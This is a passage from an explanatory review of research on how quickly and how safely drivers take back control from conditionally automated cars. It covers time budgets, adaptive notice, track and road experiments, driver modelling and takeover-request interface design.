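The choice of situations also lowers the average. Of the 520 averages, 295 came from highly urgent conditions, in which a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible. These had a mean of 2.25 seconds. The 83 averages from low-urgency conditions, which are closer to a planned handover at a motorway exit, had a mean of 3.95 seconds.

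Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers because they had found so little research on them. Their 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took back control when the car prompted them, with no emergency ahead. They took much longer than drivers in the published studies, and reading the newspaper made their times longer and more variable. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

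Stanton concluded in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers must aim at "accommodating the full range of response times". Eriksson gave 7 seconds as an example of too little notice for an ordinary handover, although some studies of emergencies had arrived at that figure.

Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver resumed control after 25.7 seconds, but may not have needed that long. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to take over quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with no reason to hurry may finish reading a paragraph, adjust the seat and check the mirrors first, but might respond to an alarm in 5 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's result is strong evidence against basing routine notice on how fast people react in emergencies, but weaker evidence that their slowest driver could not have taken over with a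 10-second warning.

It is equally hard to show that 10 seconds are enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may depend on the slowest one in 100,000 takeovers (those beyond the 99.999th percentile), for instance when the driver has fallen asleep. If 100,000 cars each made one handover a day, about one such takeover would happen every day. The participants in all 129 studies together probably did not produce one, even though each took over several times. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe time budget.

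### More notice, slower takeovers

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time to do it. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) plotted the average takeover times in the studies they reviewed against the time budgets, which ran from 3 to 30 seconds, in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*. On the line fitted to these averages, takeover time rises by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. An earlier analysis of budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds found a rise of 0.33 seconds. Drivers who have been driving manually also act 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second before a rear-end collision, so automation is probably not the cause.

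Drivers take over more slowly when they have more notice, but they still have more time left for the manoeuvre. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.27 seconds to the average takeover time, which leaves the average driver with 0.73 seconds more to act.

Slow drivers gain less from a longer time budget. McDonald and colleagues describe the spread of takeover times as growing in proportion to the average. If that holds, a driver who takes twice as long as average also uses twice as much of each extra second, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.27, which leaves only 0.46. The table applies this to an invented case with a 7-second budget and an average takeover time of 3 seconds, which is close to the published average for that budget.

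| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left for the average driver | Time left for a driver twice as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 10 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 9.2 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The slow driver benefits most from the first few extra seconds. Raising the time budget from 7 to 10 seconds more than doubles the time left for the manoeuvre, but 2.4 seconds is still very little for checking a mirror and changing lane.

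The 0.27 figure is an average across experiments that differed in much besides the budget, and individual results do not always match it. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, average takeover times were 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with budgets of 7, 11 and 15 seconds. In another, by Wan and Wu, they stayed between about 2 and 3 seconds with budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. Drivers given a 60-second countdown, however, took almost 20 seconds, which suggests that the instructions and the form of the request also affect how much of the time people use. A countdown, for instance, tells drivers how long they can wait.

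Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short average takeover time is not a sensible goal in itself. They would rather engineers gave drivers enough time, using sensors that detect problems further ahead or warnings sent between cars.

The distances involved show why this is difficult. A car covers 16.7 metres each second at 60 km/h and 36.1 at 130 km/h.

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
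|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the average in the 129 studies | 45 metres | 98 metres |
| 10 seconds, Audi's planned notice | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| 19.79 seconds, the slowest average | 330 metres | 715 metres |

The car is still driving itself during this time, so these distances show how far ahead the system must identify the point where it can no longer drive, not how far the car travels out of control. The laser scanner in Volvo's 2015 design could cover 150 metres. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 98 metres while the average driver took over, leaving 52 metres, or 1.4 seconds. Giving ten seconds' notice at that speed requires information about the road at more than twice the scanner's range.

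### No agreement on a fixed notice

The most common time budget in takeover research is 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues point out that drivers given 7 seconds in the original experiment had a poor grasp of the situation around them. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews. One considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. The other considered 10 seconds adequate but warned that the time needed depends on the driver's state and the circumstances.

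Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments, with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds for drivers to take over. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in participants and traffic situations, and partly to different definitions of success. Wan and Wu, who recommended 10 seconds, wanted a handover that was safe but also efficient. In another experiment, older people were asked how they felt about the handover, and they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

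The time drivers need also depends on speed. A lane closure 7 seconds away is 156 metres ahead at 80 km/h and 253 metres at 130 km/h. One study in the review found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

In eight of the 11 experiments on the list, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one the researchers tried, a weakness that Liang and colleagues do not discuss. Two of those eight tested only one budget. An experiment that finds 7 seconds better than 4 shows that 4 is too short, but not that 7 is enough. The recommendations are therefore better read as minimums.

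### Whether notice can be too long

Liang and colleagues argue that as the time budget grows beyond the time a driver needs, results improve, peak, and then slowly decline, in what they call an inverted U. They drew the curve from the general pattern in the 100 articles they reviewed, without fitting it to measurements, and they call for experiments that would do so.

There is good evidence that drivers take over more safely when they have more time. McDonald and colleagues report that drivers given less time crashed more and braked harder. Extra time stops helping once the driver is ready to take control.

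The falling half has less support. Liang and colleagues judge a takeover by how it feels to the driver as well as by its safety. They say safety stays high beyond the peak, and they attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and irritation. For example, a driver who looks up, sees an empty road and waits half a minute for something to happen may be annoyed without being in danger.

Long notice could become dangerous because a driver who sees no reason for the request may take it for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. In an experiment with two-stage warnings, a 7-second interval between the stages worked well, but with 9 seconds drivers paid more attention to their other task. If this happens often, drivers may learn to put off responding to the first warning.

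Giving drivers several seconds too little notice can lead to a crash, which is worse than the discomfort that usually results from giving them several seconds too much. This favours generous notice, including the 10 seconds that the United Nations regulation requires before a car may normally begin its stop. Volvo's one-minute notice is harder to judge because few experiments have tested notice that long. Volvo's own track experiment compared 9 seconds with 18.

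### A time budget for each driver

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should calculate a new time budget for each handover by estimating how long that driver will need in that situation and adding the buffer for the manoeuvre.

A driver watching an almost empty road would get a takeover request later than one typing on a phone in dense traffic, and both would have a similar amount of time left after taking over.

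The car would predict how much time the driver needs from signals it can measure. According to Liang and colleagues, signals about the driver's hands and feet, the traffic and the automation are well tested. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising but work less well in poor light or when something covers the face. Heart-rate sensors and similar devices might reveal how hard the driver is concentrating, but movement and other interference disturb their readings.

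The size of the buffer is less certain. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets on their list and got an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But most of those recommended budgets were the longest ones tested, so the right buffer could be longer.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint then ran their own experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), with 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participant did a memory task on a screen. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash blocking its lane, the participant received three beeps and a message to take control and pass the wreck. Each participant did this nine times,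 with varying traffic and memory-task difficulty.

Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds to take over. Heavier traffic made them brake harder, feel less safe and want more time. Harder memory tasks made them less satisfied and brought them closer to the wreck, but had no clear effect on how hard they braked or steered.

Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results in the study. Drivers with that much time were the most satisfied, felt the least risk and braked more gently than those with less.

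However, the experiment did not vary the buffer. The time budget was always 7 seconds and the buffer was whatever remained after the takeover, so drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were those who had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were quick, or because there was little traffic. The proposal assumes that slow drivers would do equally well with the same buffer, but they might need more than 6 seconds. The experiment also could not detect any harm from a long buffer, because no buffer could exceed 7 seconds.

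An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues varied the buffer itself, giving drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds. All the drivers completed their takeovers, and they liked 4 seconds best. The two results do not agree, though drivers' preferences may depend on the manoeuvre.

The Delft researchers based their rule on what drivers said they wanted. After each takeover, participants moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked. Drivers who took over within 3 seconds wanted a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted about 5.30 seconds. The rule adds one of these two figures to the predicted takeover time.

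Oddly, the rule gives slower drivers less notice in some cases. A driver whom the car expects to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds' notice, while one whom it expects to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smoother formula could fix this, but the rule describes the preferences of 57 people in one situation and is a poor guide to what a driver needs to stay safe.

The rule came 13 per cent closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the time budgets that participants preferred. That gain is modest, and the test was easy, because the rule came from the same participants' answers and most of them already considered 7 seconds too short. A fixed budget of 9 seconds would have been a fairer comparison. The test also appears to use the takeover times that drivers actually achieved, which a car would have to predict.

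The researchers acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive time budget. Participants also practised for ten minutes, and each takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, so they had little time to become absorbed in the task or forget about the road.

### When the prediction is wrong

If the car predicts that its driver will take over in 2.5 seconds, the Delft rule calls for 8.85 seconds' notice of a closed lane. If the prediction is right, 6.35 seconds remain after the driver takes over, which at 130 km/h is enough to stop with moderate braking of 2.8 metres per second squared.

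But if the camera misses a phone on the driver's lap, the takeover may take 7 seconds, leaving only 1.85 seconds and 67 metres. Stopping in that distance takes braking of 9.8 metres per second squared from the first instant, about the limit of grip on a dry road. So the driver has to change lane at once, with almost no time to check whether the lane is free.

Overestimating how long a driver needs is a milder error. If the car predicts 7 seconds and the driver takes 2.5, the driver has nearly 10 seconds to spare and may wonder why the car asked. Liang and colleagues warn that regularly giving drivers too much notice can make them complacent, so that they respond more slowly when it matters.

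Underestimating how long a driver needs to take over is much more dangerous than overestimating it, so a careful designer would use a time that very few drivers exceed rather than the most likely one. The more cautious the prediction, the closer an adaptive time budget comes to a long fixed one, and the less the car gains from monitoring the driver.

A wrong prediction also changes who is to blame. A driver who always gets 10 seconds knows in advance how long they have. When the time budget is adaptive, the manufacturer has estimated how much time the driver needs at that moment, so Liang and colleagues expect that unsafe outcomes may count as design failures. If the car had regularly allowed too much time, the manufacturer might accuse the driver of negligence, and the driver might answer that people had learned from the car not to hurry. The researchers recommend telling drivers that the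 notice they get is an uncertain estimate.

Adaptive budgets help only when the car can predict its limit well in advance. At 130 km/h, the 8.85 seconds in the example correspond to 320 metres, and a driver who needs 7 seconds to take over would need a warning 444 metres before the closure. The Delft researchers therefore intend their method mainly for non-urgent handovers. If another car suddenly cuts in, there is no spare time, and the automation must immediately act or call for the driver.

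## How well people drive just after taking over

A driver can take the wheel two seconds after the request and still swerve into an occupied lane, while one who needs eight seconds to put down a laptop may pass the hazard without trouble. Researchers therefore measure both takeover time and how people drive in the seconds after they take back control. If people react later, steer or brake more harshly, or stray out of their lane more often after a period of automation than in ordinary driving, the difference is called an automation aftereffect.

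Aftereffects could have several causes. Drivers may not yet have understood the traffic around them. They may have lost some of their feel for the car because they were watching a film, for example, instead of constantly adjusting their steering to what the car does. Or they may start late because their hands and feet have to get back to the controls. A carmaker can fix a late start by giving earlier notice, but a lost feel for the car may come back only with driving.

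### Late steering and hard swerves in the simulator

Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator 5 or 7 seconds to deal with a hazard after a period of automated driving. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) summarise the results. Some drivers left their lane, and the accelerations from steering and braking were two to three times those of people driving manually. Drivers with 7 seconds' notice began steering 1.47 seconds later than the manual drivers, and those with 5 seconds began 0.86 seconds later. At 120 km/h, a common speed in such experiments, a car covers 49 metres in 1.47 seconds.

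A late start is enough to make a manoeuvre harsh. Suppose a driver must move the car sideways by a certain distance, and spends half the available time pushing it across and half straightening it up. The sideways acceleration this takes is:

sideways acceleration = 4 × sideways distance ÷ time²

Because the lateral acceleration needed for a lane change varies with the inverse square of the time available, a small delay increases it sharply. In a hypothetical example, a manual driver who starts a 3.5-metre lane change 4 seconds before reaching an obstacle needs a lateral acceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared. A driver who starts 1.47 seconds later needs 2.2, two and a half times as much. A late start could therefore explain an increase of the size Gold and colleagues measured, even if their drivers had lost none of their skill.

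In most such experiments, the takeover request came when the hazard appeared. The manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel and could respond at once, while the others first had to put something down and find the controls. The comparison therefore mixes the time people need to get ready with any loss of driving ability.

### Nine seconds or eighteen

Pipkorn and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars in Gothenburg, separated the two by giving drivers notice before the hazard came into view. They recruited 56 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving and analysed data from 48, excluding the rest for missing data or for failing to keep the set distance to the car ahead. Each person spent 30 minutes on the AstaZero test track in a Volvo XC90, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h.

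For 33 participants, the car appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. These participants had practised switching the system on and off, and could use a phone, a magazine or a tablet mounted on the dashboard. The other 15, the comparison group, used adaptive cruise control, which held the distance to the car ahead while they steered and watched the road.

The takeover request was a tone and a message, with a red bar that shrank over 6 seconds. To take over, participants had to press two buttons on the steering wheel together for 0.6 seconds, much like the paddles Volvo showed in 2015. A voice then told them to drive. The hidden driver kept control until the participant had pressed the buttons, whereas in many simulator experiments touching the brake or turning the wheel ends the automation.

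The hazard was the balloon car from Volvo's earlier test of supervised driving. It was again visible briefly from a crest, then hidden until the leading car changed lane about 3 seconds before the driver would reach it. Seventeen drivers received the takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon, and 16 received it 18 seconds before. The researchers chose 9 seconds because drivers in a previous study had needed up to 6 seconds to switch off a similar system, which would leave 3 seconds to deal with the hazard.

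Nobody crashed. The two groups also got ready at much the same pace, as their average times after the request show.

| Driver's action | 9 seconds' notice | 18 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| First look at the road | 3.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| System switched off | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
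| Eyes back on the road until the car reached the balloon | 5.7 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, drivers given twice the notice took only 0.6 seconds longer to switch the system off, a difference that could be due to chance. The trend that McDonald and colleagues fitted to earlier experiments predicts an extra 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers in those earlier experiments could see the hazard and waited until it became pressing, while their own drivers had only the request to react to. If so, the tendency to take longer when given more notice may apply mainly when drivers can already see the hazard.

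The extra notice made more difference to how drivers handled the balloon car.

| | Adaptive cruise control | 9 seconds' notice | 18 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Reported seeing the balloon before the leading car moved aside | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Average time left when they began steering | 2.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Average peak sideways acceleration, in metres per second squared | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

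Most drivers given 18 seconds' notice looked up in time to see the balloon from the crest. Many then braked gently as a precaution, so they were further from it when the leading car pulled out. One passage in the paper attributes this early braking to the 9-second group, but the labels there are probably swapped, because the abstract, the discussion and the speed records all indicate that it was the 18-second group.

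The 9-second group started steering 0.28 seconds later than the cruise-control group, which put them about 5 metres closer to the balloon at 70 km/h. This difference was not quite statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the 9-second group reacted more slowly once the leading car began to move, taking 0.75 seconds to start steering, against 0.47 for the cruise-control group. Some of the 9-second group had only just looked back at the road, or were still looking elsewhere.

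The differences in harshness are about what starting earlier or later would produce. For a sideways move of 3.5 metres, the formula above gives accelerations of 1.8, 2.2 and 1.4 metres per second squared for the three groups. Each is slightly below the measured peak, and the groups rank in the same order. The drivers who had been reading or using a phone seem to have steered much as anyone would with the same time left.

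### Why nobody crashed, and how much that proves

Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the result to the order of events. Every driver was using both hands and had switched the system off before the leading car moved, so they were all driving manually when they met the hazard. The request to take over also made clear that the driver was responsible. All but one of the 33 said afterwards that they had realised they needed to act, whereas most of the drivers who crashed in the supervised test had expected the car to act.

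None of these 33 drivers hit the balloon car, whereas 8 of the 30 supervising drivers who met it did. The two results are hard to compare because they come from separate studies with different participants, who were not randomly assigned to supervise or look away. The 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control also all steered clear, without any warning, so a takeover request cannot be the only thing that prevents such crashes. The researchers' explanation is that drivers using adaptive cruise control do all the steering, so they never expect the car to steer round anything.

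The groups were also small. If one driver in ten would crash in this situation, a group of 17 would still have no crashes about one time in six.

Three drivers with 18 seconds' notice needed 10 seconds or more to switch the system off. Two of them failed at the first attempt because they released the buttons too soon or pressed beside them. The third was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues think that with 9 seconds' notice these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed. If they would have been just as slow in either group, there was about a one in ten chance that random assignment would put all three in the 18-second group. The clean record of the 9-second group may therefore be partly due to luck.

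The comparison group probably also makes the automation look better than it should. Those drivers used adaptive cruise control, which the experiment needed to keep every car at the same distance, but which is itself a form of automation. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), cites several studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later in an emergency than people driving entirely by hand. The 9-second group might have looked worse if it had been compared with manual drivers.

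The track had no other traffic, so drivers could steer around the balloon without checking whether the next lane was free. On a motorway, that check is a large part of avoiding an obstacle, and it depends on an awareness of the surroundings that a driver who has been reading does not have.

An 18-second warning is also hard to provide for this hazard. At 70 km/h the car would need information about a stationary vehicle 350 metres away, which its own sensors could not detect behind the car in front. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that other vehicles could send this information.

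### Steering through roadworks

The same team had already run a test with roadworks. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees drove four times through a narrow path of 12 cones on the track. They drove the first two passes by hand, one for practice and one as the baseline. Before each of the other two, the car drove itself for either 4.5 or 14 minutes, in varying order, while the participants played a game on a tablet. The request to take over came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone and several seconds before the car ahead moved aside to reveal the cones.

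No driver hit a cone. After automation, drivers began steering 3.2 to 3.4 seconds before the first cone, slightly earlier than the 3.0 seconds in manual driving. They also drove a little faster, reaching 68 km/h instead of 65, and less smoothly, with peak accelerations 1.2 to 1.3 times as high. Peak sideways acceleration averaged at most 1.6 metres per second squared, far below the level of about 4 at which researchers call a manoeuvre evasive.

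The roughness seems to have come from how drivers used the accelerator. When they switched the automation off, the car slowed a little while they felt for the pedal, and they then sped up to catch the leading car. They therefore reached the cones at a higher speed, and a faster car needs more sideways acceleration to follow the same path. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether the drivers had also lost some of their feel for the steering.

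The early steering is less impressive because every participant had already driven the cones twice before taking over from automation. That practice, which drivers do not get before meeting roadworks on a real road, may have hidden a small aftereffect.

Time spent in automation mainly affected whether drivers could switch the system off at the first attempt. After 14 minutes, four of the 17 drivers failed because they clicked the buttons instead of holding them down, and three drivers were still not ready when the cones appeared. After 4.5 minutes, everyone succeeded. Longer drives may have worse effects. In two simulator studies that the researchers cite, drivers did worse after 50 minutes or an hour of automation than after 25 or 10 minutes, with harder swerves and more collisions or loss of control. Another study, which compared about 5 minutes with 20, found no difference.

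### On public roads

Track experiments can include a hazard but not real traffic. The Gothenburg researchers also took 30 Volvo employees onto a busy ring road, where a hidden driver again simulated the automation. Each participant rode in automated mode four times, for about five minutes each time, and could do as they liked until the request to take over.

*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that every driver switched the system off within 10 seconds, the minimum the United Nations regulation normally allows before a car may begin to stop by itself. Drivers went through the steps in different orders, and those who had been looking at a phone or another activity were slower at every step. After 72 per cent of the take-over requests, the driver first looked at the instrument display.

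According to Pipkorn's thesis, drivers switched the automation off without having looked at the road at all in about 5 per cent of cases. These takeovers were successful by most definitions of takeover time, and some may have been quick, but the drivers took control without knowing what was in front of the car.

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded where each person was looking in the video of these drives, at ten frames per second. They compared this with where the same people looked when driving manually on the same road.

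| Period | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 75% |
| Automated driving, last 30 seconds before the request | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First 6 seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The request at first drew drivers' eyes away from the road. More than a third of them were looking ahead when it came, but a second later hardly any were, because they had turned to the display to read the message and its countdown. Three-quarters of the requests led to at least two looks at the display within 6 seconds. Drivers' attention to the road took about 15 seconds to reach its normal level, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 333 metres. The pattern did not change over the four requests, though four requests in an hour are too few to show much about the effect of months of use.

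Fifteen seconds is a poor estimate of the minimum safe notice. Drivers who look at the road less than usual risk missing something, but they may still be able to drive. The figure also comes from one particular display, which drivers had to read. A request they could understand without looking down might bring their eyes back to the road sooner.

These drivers were Volvo employees who had practised the handover several times. Rydström and colleagues tested people with no experience or training, in congested traffic in San Francisco. According to Pipkorn's summary, these newcomers took considerably longer to take over, but they did so safely and soon steered and kept their lane much as in ordinary driving. An earlier study on German motorways, also cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that drivers steadied their driving within about 5 seconds. No hazard followed the request in either study.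 The San Francisco drivers are probably most like customers on their first day, because Audi could not promise A8 buyers a demonstration.

### Why the first inputs go wrong

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a computer model of a driver who has just taken over. The model first learned to drive on a simulated motorway by trial and error, with rewards for making progress in its lane and penalties for crashing. The researchers then added three human limitations, each with an adjustable strength.

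The simulated driver misjudges distance, and its typical error grows with the distance up to a maximum:

typical error = √(error at close range² + (k × distance)²)

Here k sets how quickly the error grows. With values from the middle of the range the researchers allowed, the error is about 1 metre for a car 50 metres ahead. This matters little for judging distance but a great deal for judging closing speed, which a driver has to work out from how the distance changes. Two glimpses a tenth of a second apart, each off by about 1 metre, would make the estimated closing speed wrong by about 14 metres per second. With glimpses a second apart, the error would be about 1.4 metres per second. A driver who has watched the road for ten seconds has averaged out most of this error, unlike one who has just looked up from a book.

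The simulated driver also dislikes the looming of an object ahead. The model adds a penalty that rises as the time to arrival shrinks:

penalty = c × tanh(1 ÷ time to arrival)

Tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1. The penalty is 0.24c with 4 seconds to go and 0.76c with 1 second to go. A driver with a large c cares only about whatever is getting bigger in the windscreen, and may brake or swerve harder than the situation requires.

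Finally, the simulated driver acts late. Each movement of the wheel or pedals takes effect after a delay of up to 2 seconds. At 100 km/h, a half-second delay means the driver is steering for a position 14 metres back. The delay can also make the car overshoot, because the driver keeps turning the wheel until the car visibly responds, and by then has turned it too far. The correction is also delayed. Some cars in Gold and colleagues' experiment weaved out of their lane after a takeover, which would fit this pattern.

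These limits change from second to second as the driver settles in. The model therefore compares the last half-second of a real driver's steering and braking with its own output under different settings, keeps the settings that fit best, and uses them to predict the next 3 seconds. The aim is for the car to detect a takeover going wrong and help.

To test the model, the researchers recorded 41 people in a full-size simulator, each taking over 32 times at 100 km/h with roadworks ahead and 4 to 10 seconds' notice. Of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the model predicted 89.5 per cent at least half a second ahead and 58.5 per cent at least 2 seconds ahead. A version of the model without the human weaknesses predicted 41.5 per cent at least half a second ahead and none at least 2 seconds ahead.

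This supports the idea that drivers who have just taken over are noisy, jumpy and late, since a model with those faults predicts their crashes and a model of a near-ideal driver does not. But every takeover in the test ended in a collision, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that always predicted a crash would have scored 100 per cent. False alarms matter because software that seized control of the brakes in ordinary takeovers would create a new danger.

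The researchers also checked the inferred weaknesses against eye-tracking data. When the model's estimate of perceptual error was unusually high, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal too. This was an easy test to pass, because any overlap counted as a match and one gaze measure alone was counted as abnormal whenever it fell below the 10th percentile or above the 75th, which is about a third of the time. The participants were university volunteers with an average age of 23, so the settings may not suit older drivers.

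### How far the simulator and the road disagree

The simulator results look far more alarming than those from the Gothenburg track, where nobody crashed. Sun and colleagues' 200 collisions were about 57 per cent of those they recorded, which implies that roughly 350 of 1,312 takeovers, more than one in four, ended in a crash.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the drivers' tasks. The simulator drivers typically travelled at 100 km/h or more, had 7 seconds or less to respond, and saw the hazard when the takeover request sounded. The track drivers travelled at 70 km/h, had at least 9 seconds, and had finished taking over before the hazard appeared. Any of these differences would make the track easier. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators also exaggerate aftereffects because drivers do not feel the real forces of braking and turning. However, they knew of no experiment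 that had measured aftereffects with the same procedure in both settings, so any estimate of the simulator's own contribution is a guess.

The two kinds of study agree on how long drivers' attention takes to recover. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), people who had been looking away for at least 10 seconds when they were asked to take over also needed 15 to 20 seconds before they were watching the road as much as other drivers.

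The evidence therefore suggests that a late start is the main cause of the worst aftereffects, and that earlier notice is the remedy. Pipkorn concludes that until cars can give enough notice, carmakers should sell nothing more advanced than supervised driving. However, her own research includes the drivers who hit the obstacle in front of them while supervising a car.

How well people drive ten seconds after a takeover request remains poorly tested. By then, nearly everyone has switched the automation off and is responsible for the car, but they still look at the road less than usual. The drivers tested on a track met a hazard straight ahead on an empty road, and the swerve of the car in front drew their attention to it. A car merging from the side, with nothing to draw the driver's eye to it, would be a harder test.

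## Whether the interface can make the handover safe

A driver who has just taken over may have both hands on the wheel and still miss a car merging from the side. Defenders of eyes-off driving can argue that better design would solve much of this problem. A more noticeable warning, a reminder to check the mirrors or a camera that spots a laptop on the driver's knees might each make part of the handover safer. These are all parts of the human-machine interface: the displays, sounds, vibrations, buttons and controls through which car and driver communicate. Researchers have mostly tested the parts separately, and some have worked much better than others.

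### Getting the driver's attention

A takeover request has to reach someone who is looking at something else. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond sooner to a sound or vibration than to a light alone, probably because they notice a light only if they are looking near it. Drivers can also miss a sound if the music is loud or they are wearing headphones. That is a good reason to combine signals, as Audi did by adding jolts and a tightening seat belt.

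Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies of takeovers from Levels 2 and 3. NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, has summarised their review, which links several features of the car and the road to quicker or slower takeovers.

| Feature | Associated change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A takeover alert | 64.7% shorter |
| A head-up display | 14.8% shorter |
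| Each step up in traffic, from free-flowing to heavy | 10.8% shorter |
| Each extra second of time budget | 1.8% longer |
| Each extra lane | 14.2% longer |
| An urgent request | 36.7% longer |

A head-up display projects information onto the windscreen. For a driver who would otherwise take 3 seconds, a 14.8 per cent saving is 0.44 seconds, or 16 metres at 130 km/h. The display would also let drivers read a message while facing the traffic, whereas the request on the Gothenburg ring road drew their eyes down to the instrument display.

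The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because pooling compares experiments that differ in many other ways. A 64.7 per cent cut would shorten a 3-second takeover to about 1 second. Zhang and colleagues, who compared conditions within the same experiment, estimated the reduction at only 0.58 seconds, and their results on traffic and urgency are the opposite of the review's.

Its most useful finding is that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Danger may explain part of this, since a driver about to hit something has to act quickly and harshly. But a warning can also hurry people into acting before they have looked. If a designer chose the alarm with the shortest takeover time, even the drivers on the ring road who switched the automation off without looking up would count as successes.

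### Telling the driver where to look

Most takeover requests only tell the driver to take control. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, tested a request that first tells the driver to look around. On five consecutive days, 49 people drove the same half-hour commute in a simulator at the University of Nottingham. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each trip, on a dual carriageway, and participants could bring whatever they liked to pass the time. Most used their phones, some read or worked on laptops, and a few slept.

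On a normal day, the car gave drivers a minute's notice to prepare, then a request to take over with 10 seconds to go. On the fourth day, it met bad weather and gave only an urgent alarm, leaving drivers 10 seconds to take over.

Some participants saw only an instruction to resume control. The others first saw an instruction to check for hazards, with a countdown for each stage. The researchers reasoned that working the controls is the most basic level of driving and judging the traffic is a higher one, so a request that mentions only control sends people back to the wheel before they know what is around them.

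In the emergency, eight of the 22 drivers with the hazard message (36.4 per cent) checked both side mirrors before taking over. Of the 27 drivers without it, one (3.7 per cent) checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. The message clearly changed where some people looked, although most who received it still did not check both mirrors.

Checking the mirrors did not clearly improve the drivers' performance afterwards. Large and colleagues point out that there was little traffic nearby and nobody had to change lane, so the checks were of little use. The hazard message may also not be the only reason drivers checked. Only those who received it had a countdown, and seeing how many seconds remained may have made them more willing to take the time to look.

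The researchers also tried to keep drivers aware of what the car was doing during the automated stretch. About half had a display that showed the state of the sensors in green, amber or red. In the emergency, these drivers had looked at the road and had at least one hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the rest. But the display turned red then, the signal to take control immediately, so it may have worked as an extra alarm rather than by keeping drivers aware during the drive. Drivers with the display checked their mirrors no more often than the others.

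Over the week, participants paid less attention to the road but became better at taking over. They spent about a third of the automated drive looking at the road on Monday, and less than a fifth on Friday. Their trust in the car rose, and the emergency did not reduce it. On Monday the average driver drifted more than 2 metres to the left after taking over and had not returned to the lane 10 seconds later, whereas on Thursday and Friday the average driver stayed in the lane.

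The drift was smallest on the day of the emergency. The researchers think this was because the alarm had roused people, but practice is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement, since everyone had done three handovers by then. Most simulator experiments last less than an hour, so the people they test are probably more watchful than regular users of the system, and clumsier at taking over.

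### Asking the driver to watch first

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a car that first issues a monitoring request, which asks the driver to watch the road while the car keeps driving. The car issues a takeover request only if it then detects something it cannot handle.

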